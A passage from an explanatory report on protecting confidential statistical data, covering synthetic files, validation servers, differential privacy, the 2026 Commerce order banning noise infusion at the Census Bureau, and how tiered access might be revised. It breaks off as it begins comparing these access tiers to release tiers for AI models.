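A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than the category frequencies alone would, and a score of 1 means it gives the true category a probability of 100 per cent. Suppose 60 per cent of people are healthy. If the model gives a healthy person an 85 per cent chance of being healthy, the score is (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.625. By default, RAPID flags everyone with a score above 0.3 and reports the share of people flagged. For a continuous variable such as income, it flags predictions within 10 per cent of the true value.

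Templ and colleagues tested the measure on census data for 32,561 people, using synthpop to make five synthetic copies. The sensitive variable was whether someone earned more than $50,000. The simulated intruder knew the other variables, including education, marital status and working hours, and used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict income. RAPID flagged about 72 per cent of people in every copy. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the figure to less than 5 per cent.

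The 72 per cent figure does not mean that the file revealed that share of people's incomes. If a condition affects 10 per cent of people, RAPID flags someone who has it when the model gives them a probability above 37 per cent of having it, even if the model gives a higher probability that they are healthy. In simulations with 1,000 people, RAPID flagged about a quarter of them even when the sensitive variable had no built-in relationship with the others. Some flags may therefore reflect random variation in the intruder's model. To set a stricter threshold, staff can shuffle the sensitive variable, run the test again and count how many people it flags by chance.

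As the simulated relationships became stronger, the share flagged rose to 97 per cent and the model's accuracy rose from 70 to 98 per cent. Any file that preserves a strong relationship will allow good predictions, so agencies that disagree about inferential disclosure will also disagree about whether a high score is a problem.

Staff can also run RAPID on people whose records they did not use to build the generator. If the predictions are equally accurate for these people, the intruder is probably using a general pattern. If the predictions are much more accurate for the people whose records were used, the file is also revealing something about those individuals.

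Templ and colleagues advise against simply deleting the people with high scores, because others will then become the highest-risk cases. An agency can instead coarsen the variables that make the predictions accurate, or add noise to the attribute they predict, but both changes also weaken the relationship between the variables and the attribute for honest users. If researchers need that relationship and the attribute is sensitive, the agency can restrict access to the synthetic file itself.

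## Checking synthetic results against confidential data

An agency that publishes a synthetic file can also let users check their results against the confidential data. A validation server gives users the results of their analysis on the confidential data, while a verification server gives only a measure of how similar those results are to the synthetic ones.

### One regression from start to finish

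Suppose an economist wants to estimate how much more people earn for each extra year of education, using earnings from tax records instead of survey answers. The Census Bureau has linked tax records to answers from the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) but cannot publish the linked records. It offers a synthetic version called the SIPP Synthetic Beta. The steps below follow the procedure on the Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data* page, but the results are invented.

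1. The economist sends the Bureau a short description of the project and a list of variables. Once staff approve the application, she downloads four synthetic copies of the data.
2. She writes a program that regresses the logarithm of earnings on years of education, runs it on each copy and combines the results. The coefficient is 0.07, or about 7 per cent more pay per year of education, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.09.
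3. She makes sure that the program runs without errors and that its output follows the Bureau's rounding and disclosure rules. She then fills in a memo listing the results she wants staff to release.
4. She uploads the program and its synthetic output, and staff run the program on the confidential file.
5. Staff check the confidential output for disclosure problems, such as samples that are too small, and e-mail her what they approve. The coefficient is 0.09, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.10.

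She publishes the confidential result without ever having seen a confidential record.

### What a verification server returns

A verification server would have withheld the confidential estimate of 0.09. It might instead have returned a measure of how much the two confidence intervals overlap. They share the range from 0.08 to 0.09, which is a quarter of the synthetic interval and half of the confidential one, for an average of 0.375. A score this low is a reason for the economist not to rely on the synthetic result, but she would have nothing to publish in its place.

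A higher score can mislead. Barrientos, Williams and colleagues (2021) note in *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* that the measure never falls below 0.5 when one interval completely contains the other. The economist would learn almost nothing about education and pay from a synthetic interval of −1 to 1, yet it would score 0.505.

Researchers built a pilot verification server for the US Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on federal employees. A more recent proposal is to check a whole list of analyses at once. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, have the agency choose the analyses, and the largest acceptable error for each, before it opens a confidential test sample. For each analysis, the agency fits one model to the synthetic data and another to real data, then compares their prediction errors on the test sample.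 The synthetic file passes only if the observed gap plus a margin h is within the limit. For one synthetic file, one round of testing and a 5 per cent chance of any wrong approval, the margin is

h = √(2 ln(40A) / n)

where A is the number of analyses, n is the number of test records, and the gap can range from −1 to 1. With 4,000 test records, h is 0.043 for one analysis and 0.058 for 20. Adding analyses therefore costs little, but precision is expensive. An agency that wanted to approve a single analysis to within 0.02 would need more than 18,400 test records even if the synthetic data were perfect.

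In Opoku and Banahene's tests on public data, synthetic files from machine-learning generators at their default settings passed in one of 18 attempts in the first round, and none of the 12 files passed in the second. A file can fail because the test sample is too small, so the failures don't prove that the files were bad, but an agency would still have had no grounds for approving them.

### The SIPP Synthetic Beta

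The confidential file behind the SIPP Synthetic Beta is the Gold Standard File. Census Bureau staff made it with researchers at Cornell University, the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service. They linked survey respondents to the earnings on their W-2 tax forms and to records of retirement and disability benefits. The file covers about 783,000 people from nine survey panels, which began between 1984 and 2008. According to *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned?* (Stanley and Totty, 2024), staff could link between 72 and 84 per cent of respondents in most panels but only 47 per cent in the 2001 panel.

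Staff created the first synthetic version in 2003 and expanded it several times. The Bureau dates version 5.0 to 2010, and later releases followed.

| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | May 2013 | Monthly survey data on work, income and health insurance; state of residence |
| 6.0 | February 2015 | The 1984 and 2008 panels; tax earnings to 2011 and benefits to 2012 |
| 7.0 | December 2018 | Tax and benefit records to 2014; links between mothers and children |

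In version 7.0, staff used a series of regressions to replace every value and modelled which answers were missing. They concluded that the chance of linking a synthetic record to a real person was negligible. Disclosure reviewers at all three agencies approved the file for use outside secure facilities.

For most of the file's history, users worked on a server at Cornell. In *Using containers for analysis validation at scale*, Vilhuber (2024) describes helping to set up the first version around 2007 and maintaining its successors until the last one closed in 2022. By then the server had about 300 registered users, including users of the synthetic business file described in the previous section.

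In July 2024 the Bureau announced a new process in which users download the data to their own computers. Staff judge an application only on whether the file contains the variables the project needs, and expect to approve it within five business days. They send download links twice a month, and each link works for 48 hours.

Validation is free, but the Bureau offers it only as resources permit and limits how much output each project can have. Staff accept programs written for particular versions of SAS and Stata, and process uploads twice a month. A simple request with clean code can take as little as seven business days, though the Bureau doesn't guarantee a deadline. It strongly urges researchers not to publish synthetic results that staff haven't validated.

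The Bureau still offered this service in July 2025, when the latest file was version 7.0. Its future is now doubtful because the June 2026 order allows only coarsening and suppression in the Bureau's data products, and data synthesis is neither.

### How often the synthetic results were right

Stanley and Totty, Census Bureau economists who had helped run the validations, performed the same analyses on the synthetic and confidential files. All the analyses involved earnings, and many concerned relationships for which economists already know roughly what to expect, such as the pay gap between men and women.

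They measured the error in each synthetic result as a share of the confidential result. In the education example, the error would be 0.02/0.09, or 22 per cent. The median error was 8 per cent for descriptive statistics such as means and medians, and 24 per cent for results from regressions and other models. One study of disability insurance accounted for much of the difference, and without it the median for models was 12 per cent. Medians were more accurate than means, probably because synthesis tends to change extreme values, which affect means much more.

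A researcher may care more about whether a relationship exists than about its exact size. In *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, Stanley and Totty compared the direction and statistical significance of 94 estimates.

| Synthetic result compared with the confidential one | Estimates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same statistical conclusion | 59 | 63% |
| Missed a significant relationship | 31 | 33% |
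| Showed a significant relationship that the confidential data did not | 2 | 2% |
| Showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction | 2 | 2% |

The synthetic file rarely showed relationships that were absent from the confidential data, but it often missed real ones. A researcher who dropped every question that looked unpromising on the synthetic file could have abandoned up to 31 real findings out of 94.

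The confidence intervals were also unreliable. Synthetic intervals were nearly twice as wide as confidential ones on average (0.129 compared with 0.069) because they allow for the uncertainty that synthesis adds. Yet only 35 per cent of them contained the confidential estimate, and 48 per cent did not overlap the confidential interval. If synthesis had added only random error, at least 95 per cent of the synthetic intervals should have contained the confidential estimate. The low figure points to systematic errors in the synthesis models, which the usual variance rules cannot detect.

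Accuracy also varied greatly from one project to another. Vilhuber reports the interval overlap for six validation requests, four of them for the synthetic business file. The average overlap per request ranged from 0.10 to 0.87. Even the request that averaged 0.10 included an estimate with an overlap of 0.92, so one accurate result is weak evidence that the others in the same study are accurate.

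Stanley and Totty regard their results as a minimum for what synthetic data can achieve. Agencies can now use decision trees, which are easier to apply than the Bureau's regressions and can be more accurate. But the study covers only one file, and most of its analyses suited the data well, so researchers with more unusual questions should expect synthetic results to match the confidential data less closely.

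### Why some analyses failed

Models that follow the same people over time did particularly badly. Such a model might compare a worker's earnings before and after a disability, so it depends on how each person's earnings change. The Bureau's models instead predicted the level of earnings in each year. They used the previous year's earnings as a predictor but were not designed to reproduce the changes.

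Suppose a worker's actual earnings rise from $50,000 to $51,000, and the synthetic figure for each year has an independent error with a standard deviation of $5,000. Each figure is typically within about 10 per cent of the truth, but the difference between them has an error with a standard deviation of √2 × $5,000, or about $7,100, which is seven times the actual pay rise. These errors would have little effect on a study comparing workers whose earnings differ by $30,000, but could make the results of a study of yearly pay rises badly wrong.

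Studies that added outside data to the synthetic file fared even worse, with virtually no association between their synthetic and confidential results. Suppose a researcher adds each state's minimum wage in each year to see whether it affects pay. In the real data, earnings may rise after a state increases its minimum wage. The synthesis models did not include the minimum wage, so synthetic earnings would not necessarily rise at the same time. Some of the effect might survive through variables the models included, such as state of residence, but the researcher can't tell how much.

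If an agency published its synthesis models, users could see which relationships a file should preserve. Stanley and Totty recommend this, but the Bureau has withheld many details of the SIPP models to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original records or linking the synthetic file to the ordinary public SIPP data.

### An automated server for tax data

Manual validation takes a lot of staff time, so researchers at the Urban Institute, a US policy research organisation, are developing an automated server with the IRS. The IRS has been removing and distorting more of the information in its public tax file over the years. Tyagi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Building an Automated Validation Server Prototype*, set out four levels of access to replace the present arrangement:

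- **Basic access:** anyone can see summary tables on the IRS website.
- **Synthetic public-use file:** researchers can explore artificial tax records and test their code.
- **Validation server:** researchers with an approved application can run that code on the confidential records and receive answers with added noise.
- **Full access:** researchers with clearance can work on the unaltered records, subject to limits on what they publish.

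On the server, a researcher submits a program written in the statistical language R and sees noisy results within a secure environment. Each result uses part of a fixed privacy budget, and the researcher can use more of it to get a more accurate answer or to run another analysis. This exploratory stage has a separate budget from the results that the researcher takes out and publishes. The researcher can therefore try several versions of an analysis without releasing them all.

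### How much noise regressions need

Barrientos and colleagues tested whether such a server could protect its answers with differential privacy, which would let the server track total privacy loss automatically. They used a public tax file of 172,415 records and public data from the Current Population Survey as stand-ins for confidential tax returns. Differential privacy worked well enough for simple statistics, but regressions were much harder.

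One test repeated a published regression of women's earnings on education and other characteristics. Without noise, each year of education was associated with 17.5 per cent higher earnings. In 100 runs of the most accurate protected method, the middle 90 per cent of results ranged from 12.0 to 23.5 per cent with the privacy parameter ε at 1, and from 16.1 to 19.0 per cent with ε at 5.

The team also checked whether a researcher would reach the same conclusion from a protected result as from the original. The two counted as a match if they had the same sign and significance and their confidence intervals overlapped. The table gives the results for education under two ways of calculating the intervals, with median interval widths relative to the original.

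| ε | Matches when intervals ignore the added noise | Relative width | Matches when intervals allow for the noise | Relative width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 1.03 | 75% | 32.1 |
| 1 | 24% | 1.02 | 86% | 14.8 |
| 5 | 62% | 1.00 | 93% | 4.4 |

Intervals that ignored the noise looked precise but were often wrong. Those that allowed for it were usually consistent with the original result but too wide to be much use, except perhaps at ε = 5. Barrientos and colleagues call even this a good case. Other variables in the same regression had highly uneven distributions, and their estimates were much worse.

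Regression needs so much noise partly because the server has to protect many quantities. The tested methods add noise to the sums from which software calculates the coefficients. A regression with k coefficients requires (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 such sums, so this one, with six coefficients, requires 28. If the server divides ε = 1 equally among them, each gets less than 0.04.

The study concludes that full regression results need an ε of at least 5. Ten such regressions on the same data would use a total ε of at least 50, which offers no meaningful protection. The server could stop after one or two regressions, but few researchers would find that useful.

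The Urban Institute's current prototype takes a different approach. Differential privacy has to allow for the largest effect any possible person could have on a result, known as the *global sensitivity*. Suppose the server calculates the mean income of 1,000 people and the rules allow incomes up to $10 million. One person could change the mean by about $10,000, so at ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of about $14,000. But if the highest income in the data is $500,000 and the mean is $60,000, removing the top earner changes the mean by only about $440. Noise based on that *local sensitivity* would have a standard deviation of about $620.

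*Safe Data Technologies Validation Server Prototype* (Mendonca, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that uses a version of this method for tables and regressions. The answers are more accurate, but the amount of noise now depends on confidential records and can reveal something about them. Local noise of this kind does not provide the full guarantee of differential privacy, so an agency using it has to judge the risk by other means, such as trying to attack the server.

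The team finished a working prototype in early 2024 and tested it on public data standing in for confidential records. A trial on real tax returns may follow. The IRS list of research proposals includes a pilot that would use a validation server to study a tax credit for retirement saving, and the agency still appears to be reviewing it. No results seem to have been published, so it remains unclear how the server would perform with real users and tax records.

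### Staff time, broken code and queues

Much of the work of using confidential data moved to Census Bureau staff, although the Cornell server was supposed to make the data easier to use. Staff had to check and run each program, find the cause of any failure, and review the output. Some programs depended on files or software versions that the Bureau didn't have. Others could not run correctly on the confidential data because the researcher had copied numbers from the synthetic results instead of letting the program calculate them. Staff then had to debug the code or send it back, sometimes more than once.

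The problem is widespread in economics. Vilhuber searched more than 8,000 code collections accompanying published articles and found that only 30 per cent had a main script that appeared to run the whole analysis.

Validation initially took less than ten weeks, compared with several months to get into an enclave. It became much slower after the Bureau introduced new disclosure rules without building them into the process. An agency that changes its disclosure rules should therefore update the validation system at the same time, or validation will lose its main advantage over applying for full access, which is speed.

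Vilhuber proposes that agencies use *containers*, which package a program with all the software it needs. The agency would supply a standard container with the synthetic data, and the researcher would develop the analysis inside it. An outside computer could run the whole package as a test before staff moved it to the confidential system. This would prevent most failures caused by missing files and different software versions. But it would not speed up disclosure review, which Vilhuber considers the most important remaining bottleneck. Containers are also unfamiliar to most economists, and only 0.13 per cent of the code collections he searched used them.

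### What each answer reveals

Every answer from a validation server reveals something about the confidential data. Suppose an agency makes a differentially private synthetic file at ε = 1 and then tells a user that the exact mean income of 12 veterinarians in Alder County is $118,000. One of the 12 is the veterinarian who earns $312,400, and without her the mean would be about $100,300.

The server returns $118,000 with certainty if her record is in the data and with probability zero if it is not. No value of ε can limit the ratio between those probabilities, so the differential privacy guarantee no longer covers the agency's releases as a whole. The synthetic file still satisfies differential privacy on its own, but an intruder can combine the file with the server's answer.

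A real reviewer would probably reject a mean based on 12 people. The same problem applies to a regression on 100,000 people, though one person's effect on the answer is much smaller. Minimum sample sizes and rounding reduce the practical risk but cannot restore the mathematical guarantee. To keep it, the agency has to add noise to every validation answer and count each answer towards the total ε, with the loss of accuracy that Barrientos and colleagues measured.

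*Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation* (Ito, Hsu and Ogata, 2026) reports a small trial that measured what exact answers revealed. The researchers made synthetic records of when pupils at a lower-secondary school used an e-book reader to study mathematics.

The trial covered three years, with 120 pupils in each. The synthetic files were differentially private at ε = 1, with a small permitted probability of exceeding that limit. Four researchers analysed the files and sent 25 validation requests, which the team reviewed and answered without adding noise.

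To measure the leakage, the team simulated an intruder who knew a pupil's record and wanted to find out whether it was in the data. They compared the answers from 64 resampled datasets that included the pupil with those from 64 that did not. Validation moderately increased the risk beyond that of releasing the synthetic file alone. The risk depended more on the type of analysis than on the amount of output. One researcher's requests revealed much more than the others', possibly because that researcher used a causal inference method that is sensitive to unusual pupils. A reviewer who only counts the figures in an output could miss this. Stronger attacks than the simulated one are possible, so the true risk may be higher.

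The researchers rated most findings as confirmed in only one of the 25 requests, some in 16, and none in eight. These synthetic files preserved little of the original data, so the result is stronger evidence of the need for validation than of how synthetic data perform in general.

Verification servers also leak confidential information. If a server let users ask whether a confidential result was within any chosen distance of a synthetic one, each question could halve the range of possible values, and ten questions could narrow it about a thousandfold. Opoku and Banahene report that unrestricted queries can be used to reconstruct a protected test sample. With sufficiently precise answers, one method needs about half as many queries as there are records.

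Even an error message can disclose confidential information. If a user asks for the mean income of 47-year-old veterinarians in Alder County who earn over $300,000, a message that the group is empty reveals that the data contain no such person. Hiding the message protects the data but makes the user's code harder to fix. Agencies can reduce all these risks by limiting the number of requests and keeping a record of the answers they have released.

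### Selective reporting and exploratory work

Limits on requests might also reduce *p-hacking*, such as running many tests and reporting only the significant results. A researcher who tests 20 relationships that don't exist, using the usual 5 per cent threshold, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one significant result if the tests are independent. Stanley and Totty argue that validation makes p-hacking harder, because researchers have to settle on an analysis before they see the confidential results and can't keep requesting new versions. They suggest that journals could review papers based on synthetic results, with the validated results to follow.

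Nobody has yet shown that validation reduces p-hacking in practice, and there is reason to doubt that validation would eliminate it. An agency builds the synthetic file from the same records that it uses for validation. If an accidental pattern in the survey carries over into the synthetic file, a researcher can find it there and then see it confirmed in the confidential data. Testing whether the pattern exists in the population requires a new sample.

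Making a synthetic file less accurate makes it harder to search for results that will pass validation, but it also hides real relationships from researchers who are exploring in good faith. Economists often change their questions after seeing something unexpected in the data. On the SIPP file, they could have missed a third of the relationships that Stanley and Totty tested, and they would have had no reason to request validation of the ones they missed.

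Validation is therefore better suited to researchers who already know what they want to test than to those looking for new ideas. Several users of the Cornell server knew that the synthetic data lacked features they needed, so they used the data to prepare their analyses while waiting for permission to enter an enclave.

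## Revising the tiers when one fails or is forbidden

When an agency weakens or withdraws a tier, some of its users apply for a more restricted tier, and others make do with an old file. This happened gradually with the US Internal Revenue Service's public tax file, which lost detail as the risk of re-identification grew. It may happen faster at the Census Bureau, where a Department of Commerce order banned a class of protection methods in June 2026.

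### A tax file that stopped at 2015

The IRS public-use file is a sample of individual tax returns. Its main users are groups outside government, such as the Urban-Brookings Tax Policy Center and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, that estimate what a change in tax law would cost and who would pay. Analysts at the Treasury and Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation can use the confidential returns, so they depend on the public file much less.

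Tax returns are hard to protect because property records, company filings and news reports already reveal parts of wealthy people's finances. As it became easier to match returns to these sources, the IRS removed geographic information from its public-use file. It also combined the highest-income returns so that one record represents many taxpayers.

Merging preserves total income but can badly distort tax estimates. Suppose the IRS merges three taxpayers with incomes of $20 million, $30 million and $100 million into one record, which shows their average income of $50 million and counts three times. A 5 per cent surtax on income above $40 million would raise $3 million, all of it from the third taxpayer. The merged record gives only $1.5 million, because it puts all three taxpayers $10 million over the threshold.

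In February 2026 the latest IRS public-use file was still the one for 2015, probably because further cuts would have left too little to analyse and the planned successor, a synthetic file backed by a validation server, was not ready. The IRS had scheduled a supplemental synthetic file for November 2025, but it is unclear whether that file appeared.

Anyone without access to the confidential returns therefore has to adjust the 2015 records, usually by scaling incomes and weights to match newer published totals. Scaling can correct for inflation and population growth, but it can't show how people responded to the tax laws of 2017 and 2025. The 2025 law introduced tax breaks for tips and overtime, but 2015 returns don't separate overtime from other wages.

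In July 2026 the IRS also failed to publish tables showing which income groups use which tax breaks. According to Talking Points Memo's *Data That Would Measure the Effectiveness of Key Trump, GOP Policies*, the tables would have given some of the earliest evidence on tips and overtime. The IRS postponed them to September and then indefinitely. Barry Johnson, a former director of the division that makes them, said staff seemed to have finished the work and that the Treasury was holding it back. Outside analysts, who had already lost a current file, now also lacked the totals they needed to update the old one.

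Many tax models also use Census Bureau surveys, for example to add people who don't file a return. Johnson and Bowen warn in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the new order could therefore affect tax research too.

### What Order 216-26 bans

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), or Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June. It covers all statistical products that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis release. Staff must use coarsening where they can. They may use suppression only as a last resort, when a law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. They may not use noise infusion.

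The order defines noise infusion as adding random values to entries in a dataset, but it does not list which methods count. On 31 July the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board updated its guidance document, DS025, to clarify which do. According to Hart (2026) in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, the updated guidance counts swapping records or values as noise infusion, as well as synthetic data when synthesis is the final protection for a published product.

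Jarosz, Lee and Dick, in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?*, report that staff may still publish a random subsample or use probabilistic rounding, because these methods leave the underlying records intact. Hart adds that probabilistic rounding needs approval for each product and is not available for the 2030 census.

Probabilistic rounding shows how hard it is to separate coarsening from noise. To round a count of 12 veterinarians to a multiple of 5 and keep the average correct, staff would publish 10 with a probability of 60 per cent and 15 with a probability of 40 per cent. The error has a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with 1.4 for the banned Laplace noise at ε = 1. But the rounding error is always less than 5, while Laplace noise has no upper limit.

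The table applies these rules to the steps staff used to make the American Community Survey (ACS) public-use sample up to 2024. The Bureau has not published such a list, so the second column is an interpretation.

| Step | Likely status for new files |
|---|---|
| Keeping a random subsample of households | Allowed |
| Merging small areas and categories | Allowed |
| Rounding dollar amounts | Allowed |
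| Replacing top incomes with their state mean | Probably allowed, because the mean is not random |
| Swapping unusual households between areas | Banned |
| Modelled values for people in nursing homes and dormitories | Banned as partial synthesis |
| Modelled home values and property taxes | Banned as partial synthesis |
| Random ages in households of ten or more | Banned |
| Random changes to weights | Probably banned |

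The banned steps mostly protect people who are easy to recognise. Staff can still protect a family of twelve by showing ages in wide bands or by leaving such families out of the file, but either way researchers lose information about large families. The ban also covers exchanging top incomes in the Current Population Survey's income supplement.

### What the order leaves alone

Files that the Census Bureau has already published, such as the 2020 census and the 2024 ACS, stay available. The Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* explains that staff can also keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as they add no more.

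DS025 still permits synthetic data for testing code, including programs that a user will later submit to a validation server, and for filling in missing answers, simulation and modelling small areas. Brookings' *What's the noise?* lists the SIPP Synthetic Beta and its validation process among the exemptions, so the service should be able to continue.

Research papers are also exempt. Outside researchers in a Federal Statistical Research Data Center can still publish estimates protected with noise, and so can Bureau staff in working papers or journal articles. They must include a disclaimer that the views are their own. Hart reports that the Bureau was still reviewing joint projects that directly involve its staff.

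Under this exemption, if the Bureau can't safely publish a figure for Alder County without noise, the county may disappear from the official tables, even though a researcher who studies it in an enclave can publish a noisy estimate. The public would then get figures for the county only if someone with access chose to study it. A local planner might find a single year's figure in a journal, with no regular series to compare it with.

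The Bureau will keep adding noise for now to the data on workers and employers that it compiles from state unemployment-insurance records, because agreements with about a dozen states require it. Most of the main economic indicators already rely on suppression and will hardly change. The Bureau is still looking for an alternative to noise for County Business Patterns, a set of local business statistics that has historically used it.

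### The American Community Survey after the order

On 4 August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 one-year ACS estimates while it assessed the order, according to the Insights Association's *IA Raises Concerns About Indefinite Delay of ACS Data*. In a September letter to the Secretary of Commerce, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, said the order had directly caused the delay. The Bureau published the estimates on 29 October, about six weeks later than usual.

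The one-year estimates covered areas with at least 65,000 people, and a less detailed set covered areas with at least 20,000, according to a Census Bureau notice (2026). These limits were the same as the year before, but some detail may still have been lost, because staff could have merged categories or withheld cells within the tables. Nor can we use the limits to predict what will happen to Alder County, which has 23,000 people and never had full one-year estimates. It depends on the five-year estimates, which combine answers from five years to cover places of every size.

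The Bureau normally publishes those in December. In November its calendar listed the date of the next ACS releases only as "TBD", Talking Points Memo reported. On 4 December the Bureau gave January 2027 as the target for the five-year estimates (Census Bureau, 2026). The one-year public-use sample still seemed to have no announced date, although the previous year's had been due on 4 December (Census Bureau, *2024 Data Release Schedule*, 2025). Researchers who needed to make their own tables therefore still had to use the 2024 records.

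The survey's long-time head left on 13 November. Some people who spoke to Talking Points Memo said she had clashed with political appointees over the order, while others described more general tension with the administration. The Bureau lost an experienced manager while it was redesigning the survey's protection.

The five-year estimates will change gradually. Jarosz and colleagues explain that the 2021–2025 file will combine four years of data protected by the old methods with one year protected by the new ones. The first file protected entirely by the new methods will cover 2025–2029.

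This mixture could create false trends. In the earlier example, swapping 5 per cent of households between two areas shrank a $20,000 difference in mean income to $18,000. If the true difference stays the same every year, a five-year file containing only swapped data also shows $18,000. The measured difference then grows by $400 each time an unswapped year replaces a swapped one, until it reaches $20,000.

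| Years in the file without swapping | Difference shown |
|---|---|
| 0 | $18,000 |
| 1 | $18,400 |
| 2 | $18,800 |
| 3 | $19,200 |
| 4 | $19,600 |
| 5 | $20,000 |

A user would see inequality between the areas rise by 11 per cent although nothing had changed. The real effect is probably smaller because the Bureau swapped few records.

### Where the users go

Jarosz and colleagues expect researchers to rely more on the research data centers as public files lose detail. This is reasonable, but nobody seems to have published figures showing that applications have risen. The Bureau plans to expand the centers, while users worry about costs and about access for smaller institutions.

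The centres are a poor substitute for many users of a public file. A county planner who wants to know how many older residents live alone won't apply for Special Sworn Status and wait months for approval, and the project might not meet the Bureau's conditions. People like this may go without the data, so a count of new applications would understate the loss.

The move also gives the agency more reviewing to do. Staff check a public file once and thousands of people can then use it, but in an enclave staff must review each project and its output. If the Bureau sends more users to the centres without hiring more reviewers, everyone there will wait longer, including those who always needed confidential data.

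### The case for the order

The order makes accuracy its primary objective. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, told statisticians in August that the Bureau was meant to publish more or less what it collects. Bureau officials argued that noise erodes public trust by changing published figures in ways that are hard to explain.

The secrecy around swapping supports part of this argument, since users can account for coarsening but not for undisclosed swaps. The argument is weaker against the 2020 census system, because the Bureau published how much noise it added.

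Officials also said that the balance between accuracy, detail and confidentiality is a policy choice. Hart agrees and cites epsilon, which Bureau staff had long presented as a technical setting although it determines how much disclosure risk the public bears. An elected government can reasonably claim the right to make that choice. The Department concluded that, because the choice was one of policy, it did not need the public review that normally accompanies a change of statistical method.

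The evidence for a loss of trust is thin. Jarosz and colleagues report that officials offered anecdotes but no research. According to MTPR, a Department spokesperson told NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the statistics, but gave no examples when asked.

### The case against it

Critics of the order mainly object that the Bureau can't publish the same tables without the noise. The Bureau has not changed its interpretation of Title 13, so it still may not publish anything that lets someone re-identify a respondent. If staff can't alter a risky figure, they have to merge it with others or leave it out, and users get less detail.

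Small places will lose the most. Quinterno (2026), who coordinates North Carolina's state data centre, notes in *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* that 21 per cent of the state's counties have fewer than 20,000 people. Without detailed figures, officials may not be able to calculate a county's cancer rate or map its empty homes.

Suppression can also spread beyond the figure that needs protection. Suppose a table counts veterinarians in three counties by three age groups, with a total for each county and each age group. Alder County has one veterinarian in the youngest group. If staff blank only that cell, anyone can recover the 1 by subtracting the county's other two figures from its total. Staff therefore have to blank a second cell in the same row. Anyone could still recover both figures from the column totals, so staff also have to blank one more cell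 in each of those columns, bringing the number of blanked cells to four of the nine.

Coarsening can also fail to protect people when an agency publishes many tables. Suppose one table shows that Alder County has 11 veterinarians under 65, and another shows 12 under 67. Exactly one of them must be 65 or 66, although neither table gives such a narrow age range. Rounding both counts to the nearest 10 would prevent this, but the counts would be too crude to show whether the county was gaining or losing veterinarians.

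Census redistricting data have the same problem on a much larger scale. According to Jarosz and colleagues, the Bureau last published such a file without noise after the 1980 census. That file had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block-level figures only for some areas. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, expects most people who draw electoral maps to find a coarsened 2030 file unusable. He has a stake in the dispute because he led work on the system that the order rules out, but his attack on the 2010 tables is the best evidence of what detailed tables can reveal.

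Critics also object to how the Department made the decision. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* points out that the order took effect immediately, without public comment. At the August meeting, at least three speakers accepted that prioritizing accuracy is a policy choice but argued that the agency's experts should choose the method. This distinction is persuasive, because the Department could have set a limit on error or required the Bureau to explain its noise, then let staff find the method that met that requirement and preserved the most detail.

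Some critics suspect a political motive. Talking Points Memo traces the ban to false online claims that differential privacy had shifted power towards Democrats. Jarosz and colleagues cite leaked plans that use the order as a reason to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census. These reports help explain the distrust, but the statistical objections would apply whatever the motive.

The order will probably make some published figures easier to interpret, and people who use data on large areas may lose little. How much small places lose depends on how much detail the Bureau withholds from the five-year estimates and the 2030 census. If the Bureau still publishes most of that detail, the main drawback could be weaker confidentiality.

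### A checklist for changing a tier

Both cases suggest steps for an agency that has to weaken, replace or withdraw a tier.

1. Test the new version against everything already published from the same records, because the agency can't recall those files. If the Bureau reissued the 2021–2024 ACS records without swapping, an intruder could compare the two versions and find the households that had moved. Applying new rules only to new data, as the Bureau plans to do, avoids this.

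2. Have a working substitute before stopping the old product. The IRS had a plan for a synthetic file and a validation server, but users still had only the 2015 returns. At the Census Bureau, staff marked the page *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* as out of date and promised new guidance once they had finalised their plans. An agency that discovers a serious disclosure risk may have to stop releases at once. The Department's stated concern was accuracy, so it could have let the old methods continue until replacements were ready, as the Bureau is doing for the state employment data.

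3. Give users test data early enough for their complaints to change the design. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to release a demonstration product in mid-2027. It will include a simulated version of the unprotected census file, so that outsiders can measure both the accuracy and the protection of the proposed tables. The Bureau's August plan mentioned no similar product for the ACS, although the ACS was the first of the two to change.

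4. Measure the break between the old and new series. Staff can process one year's data both ways and publish the average difference for large groups. They should not publish both sets of records or detailed tables, because the differences between them could reveal what the old method had hidden.

5. Replace the method of measuring risk as well as the method of protection. Coarsened and suppressed tables have no epsilon to add up across releases, and Hart lists the replacement for this accounting among the questions that the Bureau has yet to answer. Until staff have one, they should at least repeat the reconstruction attack on the full set of planned tables.

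6. Work out who will lose access and what the next tier can absorb. Download records and citations can show who uses the public file and for what. If many users need only a few local figures, the agency could produce those itself, which would be cheaper than reviewing hundreds of applications. If they need to run their own analyses, it should add reviewers or a validation server before the public file loses its detail.

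7. Keep the old system in working order if the decision might change. A later administration could revoke the order before the 2030 census, but the Bureau could return to noise quickly only if it still had the code and staff who understood it. It also couldn't use noise to protect records that it had already revealed through more exact tables.

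## Building comparable tiers for AI models

A developer with a strong AI model can offer outsiders several versions of it, much as a statistical agency does with a survey. The table pairs each statistical tier with its nearest AI equivalent. It lists licensed files separately because at least one well-known AI model was released that way.

| Statistical tier | Nearest AI equivalent | What the user can do |
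|---|---|---|
| Public-use file | Open weights of a weaker model | Download, run and modify the weaker model |
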